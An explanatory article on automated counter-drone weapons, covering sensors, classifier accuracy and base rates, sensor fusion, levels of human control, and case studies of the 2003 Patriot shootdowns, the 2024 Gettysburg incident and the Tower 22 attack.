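# Automated counter-drone weapons: sensors, classifier accuracy and adversarial attack

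## How an automated system decides to fire at a drone

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and a means of stopping a drone, such as a gun, a missile, an interceptor drone, a laser or a radio jammer. Armed forces, the main users, built most of their older air defences to find fast jets at high altitude, but small drones fly low and slowly, cost little and often arrive in groups. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a Center for a New American Security study, describes an October 2023 attack in which militias sent two explosive drones at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq. American forces shot down one, but the other, though damaged, got through and injured several soldiers.

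Software now handles many of the steps between the first sensor reading and the shot. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from labelled examples, distinguish drones from birds and other objects. Some systems can fire without a human decision on each target. A false engagement occurs when a system uses force or jamming against something that was not a hostile drone. A missed attacker is a hostile drone that nobody engaged in time. Many adjustments that reduce one of these errors increase the other.

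### From first detection to damage check

Suppose a small quadcopter flies toward a base. A radar there transmits pulses and measures the energy that comes back. It also picks up receiver noise and reflections from the ground, so the software counts a return as a detection only if it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches drones with fainter returns but lets in more noise. Engineers describe this trade-off with two probabilities. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026), an open-source project on detecting drones by sound, defines the probability of detection as the chance of an alarm when a drone is present, and the probability of false alarm as the chance of an alarm when none is.

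One detection gives a position at one moment. The U.S. Army manual *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) calls this a location and uses "track" for a compilation of locations over time. To build a track, the software predicts where the object should be at the next measurement, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects its estimate of position and speed. The size of the correction depends on how noisy the sensor is. If the quadcopter goes behind a building and detections stop, the software can continue the track for a while on prediction alone, or drop it and start again later. When two objects cross, it can attach new detections to the wrong one.

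Classification means deciding what kind of object the system is tracking, and it relies on the track. The object's speed and path are evidence, since a bird and a quadcopter tend to move differently, and the track also shows where to point a camera. A trained model usually produces a score for each possible class, so somebody has to choose a second threshold, this time for the score.

The next step is identification, which means deciding whether the object is hostile, friendly or neutral. The Army manual treats classification as part of identification, but the two use different evidence. Both sides may fly the same model of drone, according to the manual, so even a perfect classifier of drone types cannot determine whose drone it is. Positive identification uses observed characteristics, such as a visual match or a coded reply from the aircraft. Procedural identification compares the object's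 position, height, heading and timing with the agreed plan for friendly flights. Positive identification is the manual's preferred method, but units are expected to combine the two in practice, partly because many friendly drones carry no equipment for sending a coded reply.

Some tracks stay unknown, and a standing order determines whether troops may fire on them. Under "weapons free", troops may engage any drone not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only drones identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. A change from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" therefore makes an unknown quadcopter a permitted target, even if the sensors and software stay the same.

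Firing at a drone requires a more precise track than warning of one. Soldiers can take cover knowing only a drone's rough direction, but a gun must point to where the drone will be when the round arrives. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe how a microphone or radio receiver first detects an object, then cues a radar, or a camera with a laser rangefinder, to confirm that it is a hostile drone and measure its position accurately enough to aim a weapon.

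The damage check after a shot requires a sensor that has kept the drone in view. For this reason, the U.S. Army keeps other sensors tracking the drone throughout the engagement. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, written at Romania's Land Forces Academy, Grigoraș and Mușat describe confirming the intercept visually or digitally, then trying again if the drone is still flying. Jamming complicates the check because a drone that has lost its control link may still be in the air, and under the Army's manual, troops keep jamming until the drone is inoperable.

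Errors add up from step to step. For example, if detection, tracking, classification, identification and engagement each succeeded 95% of the time, and failures at each step were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 77% of the time.

### What each sensor measures

Radar measures distance from the delay of the echo, bearing from the direction of the antenna beam, and speed toward or away from the antenna from the change in the echo's frequency, the Doppler effect. It works at night and in most weather, and usually has a longer range than other sensors, but it is poor at telling small objects apart. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites experiments in which small drones and birds had similar radar cross-sections, the measure of how large an object appears to a radar. Spinning propellers help to distinguish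 drones from birds. Each blade moves toward the radar and away again many times a second, which adds a pattern of small frequency shifts around the main echo, called the micro-Doppler signature. That pattern is fainter than the echo from the drone's body, so a radar can detect a distant drone before the software has enough signal to classify it. Hills, buildings and trees also produce reflections, called clutter, and a low-flying drone can disappear among them.

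A radio receiver transmits nothing itself but picks up the control, telemetry and video signals that pass between a drone and its operator. Software then compares their frequency, bandwidth and timing with a library of known drones. The Pentagon's Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates American drone defence, stresses in a public guide that this matching does not require decoding the signal's content, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Issues Counter-Drone Sensor Guide Emphasizing Privacy Protections*. Several receivers together can locate the operator as well as the aircraft. The method fails when a drone emits no radio signal, which may be the case on a pre-programmed route. It also fails when an operator steers the drone through an optical fibre, as *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) notes. If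 the library is out of date, the receiver may pick up a new model's signal without the software finding a match. *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025) recommends pairing radio listening with radar because radar still gets an echo from a drone with no active link.

Cameras, which record visible light or infrared radiation, are usually used to confirm what another sensor has found, because an operator can check the image by eye. They need a clear line of sight and work less well in fog, rain or cloud. Visible-light cameras also need enough light. Infrared cameras work in the dark but depend on a difference in temperature between the object and its background, and the electric motors of small drones give off much less heat than a jet engine.

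Microphones pick up the sound of a drone's rotors. A rotor with N blades turning at Ω revolutions per minute produces a tone at N × Ω / 60 hertz, so two blades at 6,000 revolutions per minute give 200 hertz, with fainter tones at 400, 600 and so on. Software looks for this series of tones. Shulman notes that vehicles and generators produce their own low-frequency series, which makes them hard to tell from drones. Sound also fades quickly, losing 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, and the air absorbs the higher tones first, so only the lowest tones of a distant drone can be detected. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell to 70% at 100 metres, with wind noise a further handicap. But microphones are cheap enough to deploy in very large numbers. Ukraine has attached them to mobile-phone towers across the country to track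 Shahed attack drones, whose engines are loud, and to direct mobile gun teams toward them.

Sound also arrives late, because it travels at about 343 metres a second. The noise of a drone 1 kilometre away takes nearly three seconds to arrive. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers about 145 metres in that time, and software that aims a weapon has to allow for this movement.

### Size, distance and time

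A radar wave spreads out on its way to the drone, and the echo spreads again on its way back. The power of the echo therefore falls with the fourth power of distance. In the standard radar equation the received power is

P = Pt · Gt · Gr · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · R⁴)

where, in the notation of *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026), Pt is the transmitted power, Gt and Gr are the gains of the transmitting and receiving antennas, λ is the wavelength, σ is the radar cross-section and R is the distance. Setting P to the weakest echo that the receiver can separate from noise, and solving for R, gives a maximum range that varies with the fourth root of σ. A target 100 times smaller comes into range at about a third of the distance (100 to the power of one quarter is 3.16). A radar that detects a one-square-metre object at 10 kilometres would detect a drone of 0.01 square metres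 at roughly 3.2 kilometres. More power helps only slowly, because doubling the range takes sixteen times as much.

A radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres is realistic for a small drone. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) reports that small, slow, low-flying targets are often below this value, which is −20 decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm). Aircraft designers typically speak of stealth at 0.1 square metres or less, so a cheap quadcopter can have a tenth of that cross-section without being designed for stealth. The same paper reports tests by the UK Civil Aviation Authority in which standard airport-surveillance radar could not reliably track small quadcopters beyond 500 metres.

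Measurements of drones' radar cross-sections collected in *MIMO OFDM-Enabled ISAC for Low-Altitude Non-Cooperative UAV Surveillance* (2026) range from about −40 to 5 dBsm and fluctuate with the viewing angle. By the radar equation, a drone at the top of that range can be detected thirteen times as far away as one at the bottom. Because of the fluctuation, the tracking software can lose a turning drone's signal for several measurements before it returns.

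Small drones are also hard for cameras to identify at long range. A drone 0.3 metres wide at a distance of 1 kilometre spans 0.3 milliradians (a milliradian is the angle that one metre spans at a kilometre). If each pixel covers 0.1 milliradians, the drone is about 3 pixels wide. *EventRadar* (2026) notes that long-range detection therefore cannot use shape, the cue on which most image classifiers depend. A stronger lens puts more pixels on the drone but shows less of the sky. At 0.1 milliradians per pixel, a sensor 1,920 pixels wide covers about 11 degrees, so covering the whole horizon would take about 33 views side by side. Such a camera therefore normally waits for a radar or another wide-angle sensor to supply a direction.

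The shorter the detection range, the less time there is to respond. A drone flying at 50 metres a second, close to the 100-knot ceiling of the smallest class in the U.S. Army manual, arrives in 20 seconds if it is first detected at 1 kilometre and in 10 seconds if it is first detected at 500 metres. Many drones fly more slowly. A handbook that Task Force 401 released in July 2026 gives speeds of 20 to 45 miles an hour for small commercial models, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. At 45 miles an hour, a drone takes about 50 seconds to cover 1 kilometre.

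Every step in the sequence uses some of this time. If building a firm track takes 3 seconds, turning a camera and classifying the image takes 4, and a person's decision takes 6, then 7 of the original 20 seconds remain for the weapon to aim, fire and reach the drone, and for any second attempt. These durations are invented, and real ones vary widely between systems, but the example shows why designers who want to save time look first at the human decision.

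### How often an alarm is right

Developers usually report a classifier's performance as precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of real drones that raise an alarm, which is the same as the probability of detection. Raising the alarm threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

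Average precision summarises performance over all thresholds. The tester ranks the model's alarms from most to least confident and notes the precision at each point in the ranking where a real drone appears. The tester then averages those values over all the real drones in the test, counting zero for any drone the model missed. In a test with four drones, for example, the model might raise five alarms, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. The precisions at those points are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed drone adds 0, so the average precision is 0.69. An image detector's alarm counts as correct only if the box it draws overlaps the drone's true position by a set amount, often half.

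A classifier can score well on a test set because the test is flawed. Shulman examined a public collection in which 1,332 drone sound files came from only 257 continuous recordings. Splitting the files at random puts slices of the same recording into both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by recognising the recording. When Shulman kept all slices of each recording on the same side of the split, a simple classifier's detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 93.7% to 87.5%.

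To judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, an operator needs the base rate (the share of tracked objects that are hostile drones) as well as a reliable test score. The table shows two invented cases with the same classifier, which flags 95% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

| Illustrative figures | Quiet day | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objects tracked | 1,000 | 120 |
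| Hostile drones among them | 5 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4.75 | 95 |
| False alarms | 19.9 | 0.4 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 19% | over 99% |

On the quiet day, about four in five alarms are set off by a bird, a balloon, a friendly drone or another harmless object. Even if the classifier caught every hostile drone, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 20%. Reducing false positives would help more, but the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05% to make nine in ten alarms correct. During the mass attack, the existing classifier already meets that standard. A rule that lets the software fire on its own alarm could therefore be tolerable during the mass attack but reckless on the quiet day, and a base can go from one situation to the other within minutes.

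The number of false alarms also depends on how many decisions the system makes. Shulman's neural network detected 93.8% of drones at a false-alarm rate of 1%, judging one-second sound clips. If it judged one clip every second, it would produce 864 false alarms in a day without drones. Tracking removes many such errors because random false alarms seldom repeat along a plausible flight path. Tracking alone will not remove false alarms caused by birds, which do follow plausible flight paths.

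### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors to make one judgement about a track. The usual argument for it is that different sensors fail under different conditions. Darkness stops an ordinary camera from working but doesn't affect radar. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025), for instance, reports better results outdoors from combining radar with a directional microphone.

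How much fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs. Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of hostile drones and their failures are independent. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the pair misses a drone only when both fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. If both must detect the drone, the pair succeeds 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time and misses 19% of drones, nearly twice as many as one sensor alone.

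The either-sensor rule produces more false alarms than the agreement rule. If each sensor wrongly flags 2% of harmless objects, the either-sensor rule flags almost 4% and the agreement rule 0.04%. On the quiet day in the table, about 11% of alarms would be correct under the first rule and about 91% under the second. The choice of rule is therefore a tradeoff between missed attackers and false engagements. Many systems apply the agreement rule implicitly. When a camera looks only where a radar directs it, for example, the system misses any object that the radar misses.

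The figures above assume that the sensors err independently, but sensors at one site share some causes of error. A hill that blocks the radar beam also blocks the camera's view, and heavy rain weakens both sensors. If half of each sensor's misses come from a cause that defeats both at once, the either-sensor rule misses about 5% of drones, five times the figure for independent sensors. If all of their misses are shared, it misses 10%, the same as one sensor alone. Shared causes also raise the agreement rule's false-alarm rate, since a large bird can look like a small drone to a radar and like a dark speck to a camera.

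Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, Task Force 401's handbook attributes most detection failures to interactions between terrain, radio conditions and data networks that planners had not modelled, and fewer to defective equipment. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026), a review of the handbook, uses this to explain why some systems work well on a test range and then fail in the field. Neither source gives failure rates, but their explanation implies that multiplying the miss rates from two separate laboratory tests will usually underestimate the combined miss rate.

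### Who can stop an engagement

Counter-drone systems can operate at three levels of human control. In an operator-approved system, a person approves each engagement. An operator-supervised system engages unless a person stops it. In an unsupervised system, no person can intervene. Military writers often call these "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop".

Operator-approved and operator-supervised systems can look identical on a screen, with the same track, the same label and the same person watching. If that person hesitates, an operator-approved system does not fire, so its likely error is a missed attacker. An operator-supervised system fires unless the person stops it, so its likely error is a false engagement. When most alarms are false, as on the quiet day, the supervisor would have to step in correctly again and again, with only a few seconds each time,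 to prevent harm.

Grigoraș and Mușat argue for moving away from individual approval because operators in current systems must examine each radar track and activate each weapon by hand, which overloads them and leaves gaps for a group of drones to exploit. They would have people, helped by software, keep the authority to identify targets, but would automate the choice of weapon and the engagement itself. They consider full autonomy potentially viable where the threat is severe or the risk of using the weapon is minimal.

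The time calculation supports the first half of this argument. A person who needs 6 seconds for each target can approve only three in 20 seconds, however many arrive. The second half is weaker. The two authors expect automated selection of the response to be free of human error, but offer no test results. Their scheme also relies on the human identification staying attached to the right object. If the tracking software confuses two crossing tracks after a person has marked one as hostile, the system can engage the wrong aircraft even though the engagement was properly authorised. Task Force 401 is more cautious in its handbook. It uses AI to sort sensor data and flag anomalies and leaves the decision to engage with people, although it expects wider latitude for autonomy in combat than in homeland defence.

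### Unfamiliar, imitated and altered inputs

All the figures so far treat a classifier's error rates as fixed. Three things can change them.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it can occur without anyone intending it. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) used Ukrainian recordings from microphones high on communication towers and from others about a metre above the ground near the front, where there is speech, music and machinery in the background. The researchers tuned their models on winter recordings and tested them on spring recordings from combat zones. The drones sounded much the same in both seasons, but the background noise at the front-line microphones had changed markedly. A model can therefore receive unfamiliar data even when the enemy flies the same aircraft.

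A spoofed signature is a radar, radio, heat or visual appearance made to resemble that of another object. The sensor measures what is really there, and a human expert might misidentify the object from the same reading. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that convincing decoys of military equipment increasingly need heat, radar and radio signatures as well as the right shape, which makes them more expensive and scarcer. Checking a track with several kinds of sensor therefore makes deception more expensive, provided that the imitation reproduces only some of the signatures those sensors measure.

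An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered object need not look like anything else to a person. The model separates classes by statistical patterns that only partly match the features a person would use, so a small, well-chosen change can switch its output between "drone" and "not a drone". Adding training data from new sites and seasons, the usual remedy for distribution shift, does not by itself remove this weakness, because the attacker searches for whatever errors remain.

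## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An air-defence system can fire at the wrong aircraft even when its software uses no machine learning and nobody is trying to deceive it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers to defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Although it is not a counter-drone system, its crews depend on the same sequence of tracking, classification, identification and engagement as crews who operate counter-drone weapons.

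Patriot is operator-approved in its semi-automatic mode and operator-supervised in its automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). The paper traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost any object approaching through Safeguard's airspace would have been a threat, but Patriot covers lower, busier airspace where friendly aircraft also fly.

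When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through every step by hand. Hawley argues that the Army came out of the war trusting automatic mode too much, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado, 22 March

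The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. A symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was flying straight at them.

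The battery then ran an identification friend or foe (IFF) check, in which an interrogator sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a broken transponder or a missing code can also prevent a reply.

The Tornado did not reply. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during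 the mission. A power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well, yet the board judged that the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired under standing self-defence rules, which let the battery act without permission from headquarters. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The ministry's description of the battery as operating "autonomously" refers to this separation from headquarters, not to software firing by itself. The ministry does not say which engagement mode the battery was in. Hawley's account implies it was in automatic mode, since the measure commanders took after the accident allowed units to remain in that mode.

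U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it criticised the rules and listed eight contributory factors. One was the aircraft's route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The British explanation is more convincing because transponders do fail, and a narrower classification rule, a better view of the surrounding air traffic or a longer wait might each have saved the aircraft.

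### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley believes the commanders wanted each target checked again before a launch.

Eleven days after the first accident, Patriot missiles destroyed one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the published accounts, the operators thought they faced an Iraqi missile, but the accounts differ on how they came to fire.

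The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the air-defence command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

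In Hawley's version, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for a target near the predicted position with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. A 2004 press account in the AI Incident Database lends some support to the idea of a false track, describing Patriot crews in Iraq whose displays showed incoming ballistic missiles that were not there.

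The appropriate remedy depends on which account is correct. If Central Command was right, people deliberately approved the shot because they trusted reports that seemed to confirm one another. The batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because they used the same kind of radar and classification logic. If Hawley was right, nobody at the command centre meant to fire, and a clear warning that the batteries were in automatic mode might have prevented the launch. Neither account includes the result of a transponder check or the time available for the decision.

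### Why the classification rules failed

Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. An anti-radiation missile descends toward a radar and sends no reply. A jet with a failed transponder can look much the same if it descends toward the radar to land. The British board found that the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent.

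The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might have missed an unexpected weapon, but they would have excluded many flight paths that only a friendly aircraft was likely to follow.

This resembles distribution shift, although the software did not learn from data. Programmers wrote its rules for one set of conditions, and the Army used them in another. A programmer can read such a rule and see why it produced a given label, which is harder with a neural network. But this did not help the crew, who saw only the resulting symbol and had a minute to act on it.

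The rule also classified the aircraft from a short stretch of its flight. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and engage early.

### A rare error among 41,000 flights

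The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, set up a task force to examine Patriot's performance in the war. The task force judged that Patriot did well against its intended targets. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

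The task force noted that the Patriot units deployed, about 60 in all, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each unit observed each of the 41,000 flights once, the upper limit is 2.46 million observations. At that limit, an error rate of one in a million would produce two or three errors. Few aircraft can have passed within range of every unit, so the true number of observations was probably lower and the error rate higher.

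Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The system shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, but it engaged two friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were false. A tester who looked only at the error rate per track would miss this, the base-rate problem described earlier. Demonstrating a very low error rate also takes a very large test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent tracks without an error.

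The same arithmetic applies to silent transponders. If only 1% of friendly flights had failed to answer, 41,000 sorties would have produced 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine enemy ballistic missiles. Silence would then have been a poor reason to fire unless other evidence clearly distinguished friendly aircraft from missiles. The real failure rate is not public, but the task force found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly". Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

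Patriot units also had little information to help them correct a mistaken label. The task force found that American air-defence systems lacked the communication links and software to match one another's tracks reliably, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after a cockpit warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft.

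### Automation bias and vigilance

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why Patriot crews had not caught the errors. Vane described their working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and worried about their vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation".

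Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, tends to decline when nothing happens for hours. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, and even an alert operator can show it. The Tornado case fits automation bias better, since the Patriot crew noticed the track and watched the system check for a transponder reply. They then trusted the system, as they had been trained to do.

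The laboratory's inquiry, the Patriot Vigilance project, ran through the summer and autumn of 2004. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes how the staff read documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and observed Patriot training and operations. The staff recommended redefining the operators' role to give them meaningful oversight of the system, and raising the expertise of the people who ran engagements.

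This retrospective study of a few accidents had no comparison group, so it can identify plausible causes but cannot measure how often crews accept a wrong classification, or by how much better training would reduce that rate. The investigators also knew how each engagement had ended, which makes it easy to overestimate how obvious the error should have been. Hawley sees this hindsight bias in an Army board's conclusion that there had been enough evidence to abort the F/A-18 engagement after launch. The board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

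Hawley had also warned of the problem before the war. An unpublished 1992 paper applied existing research on automation to air defence, and Hawley (1994) returned to the subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*. Hawley reports being told by a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley claims to be able to predict only what kinds of accidents will occur, not how many or when.

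*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a review of earlier research based on the 1992 paper, identifies two ways in which automation can weaken an operator's ability to step in. Operators who no longer control each step can lose situational awareness, meaning their understanding of what is around them and what is likely to happen next. Their skills also decay from lack of use. Both problems matter most when the software fails and the operator has to take over quickly. An operator can therefore have the authority to stop a shot but no realistic chance of recognising that it is wrong.

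But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked information. Their display identified the aircraft as a missile, its transponder was silent, and the battery had no direct data link to headquarters. The British board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Telling operators to be more sceptical would achieve little unless they had another source to check the label against, and an operator who doubts every alarm will sooner or later delay firing at a real missile.

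### Can training, displays and rules make supervision work?

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control over major actions and changing the software, displays and training to support this. In extracts that Hawley and colleagues quote, the task force also called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Before the war, crews had learned to recognise standard threats but had little practice in spotting false alarms.

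Better displays could address some of the failures. Design rules from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require automated systems to have a manual override and to alert users when the automation has failed or degraded, or when someone has selected a potentially unsafe mode. A mode warning would have been relevant to the order that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case. For the Tornado, the warning would have been useful in the cockpit, where it could have prompted the aircrew to follow the existing procedures for flying without a working transponder.

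Hawley accepts that some attacks require a high degree of automation, such as a large salvo of ballistic missiles that would overwhelm people approving each shot. He thinks crews can use automation prudently if they treat the system as fallible, learn from experience when to trust it, and train on difficult cases. Air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines show that organisations can operate complex systems with very few serious accidents. Hawley argues that Army Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. The Army also moves operators to other jobs before they become proficient. Simulators only partly help, because it is hard to design realistic training for extreme situations nobody has foreseen.

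After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight to Patriot's engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. This is the best available evidence on whether the reforms worked, and it is discouraging, although Hawley gives no error rates from before or after them.

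The most drastic change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the U.S. Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, prohibited them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission, and Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq launched no more of them at defended areas. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

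The head of RAF Strike Command called for a transponder check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The ministry reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. These measures would reduce the number of friendly aircraft flying without a working transponder, which would help air-defence crews without requiring them to make better decisions within a minute.

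### The cruiser Gettysburg, 2024

Several of the same causes recurred in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked the ships that night. Navy investigators found repeated faults in the cruiser's IFF system and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was down. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and had tagged the two jets as "unknown", as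 Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts. After the first report of the engagement, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order from the officer responsible for giving one. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes; the ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its strike group. Unlike the 2003 launch that Hawley describes, these launches followed a commander's decision to fire, so a requirement for human approval would not have prevented them. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, and found that the IFF software problem affected other ships.

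## Human misjudgements in Jordan in 2024 and Texas in 2026

Patriot's software labelled each track, and its crews had to decide whether to believe the label. At Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, the radars gave no label, so the crew had to work out what each object was. In Texas two years later, federal personnel twice fired a laser at what they believed was a threatening drone. As far as the published accounts show, people made the judgement each time. These cases give some idea of how people perform at the task that automation would take over, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody has published how many objects the same crews judged correctly.

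### Tower 22, 28 January 2024

Tower 22 housed about 350 troops near Jordan's border with Syria and Iraq. The fullest public account of the attack is a Washington Post article, republished by Stars and Stripes (2025), that draws on the Army's investigation. The investigators' report runs to more than 4,500 pages, and the Army withheld more than half of them.

Just after 4 a.m., the night crew in the base's operations centre received a warning that a Telegram channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. The base's second-in-command told the crew to "stay vigilant". At 5:30 the crew was watching an American drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later their screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the American drone as it came in to land, and the base's powerful surveillance camera stayed pointed at it. Nobody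 assessed the object as a threat or told the base to take cover. At 5:35 people heard a low whirring, like a lawn mower, and then the attacking drone exploded in the living quarters. It killed three soldiers, William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett, and wounded more than 70 other people.

Four minutes is a long time in drone defence. At the 50 metres a second used in the earlier examples, the drone would have flown 12 kilometres in that time, though the public account does not give its actual speed.

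The day after the attack, two officials told the Associated Press that troops might have mistaken the enemy drone for a returning American one and let it pass, according to West Hawaii Today's *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan* (2024). About a week later, The Intercept (2024) cited a preliminary military investigation that concluded the base never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low for an antiquated radar. The Army's full investigation contradicts both accounts. It found that the radar picked up an unknown object, which the crew failed "to interrogate or assess".

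The remedy depends on which account is right. If troops confused two aircraft, they needed better information about where friendly drones were. If the radar detected nothing, they needed a better radar. If an object stayed on the screen for four minutes and nobody examined it, a longer detection range would have helped little.

The full investigation deserves the most weight because it came last and drew on the crew's own statements. Crew members told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, but they recalled two objects that they had judged to be birds or too far away to be a concern. The investigation leaves open whether one of these objects was the drone. If it was, someone assessed its track and misjudged it.

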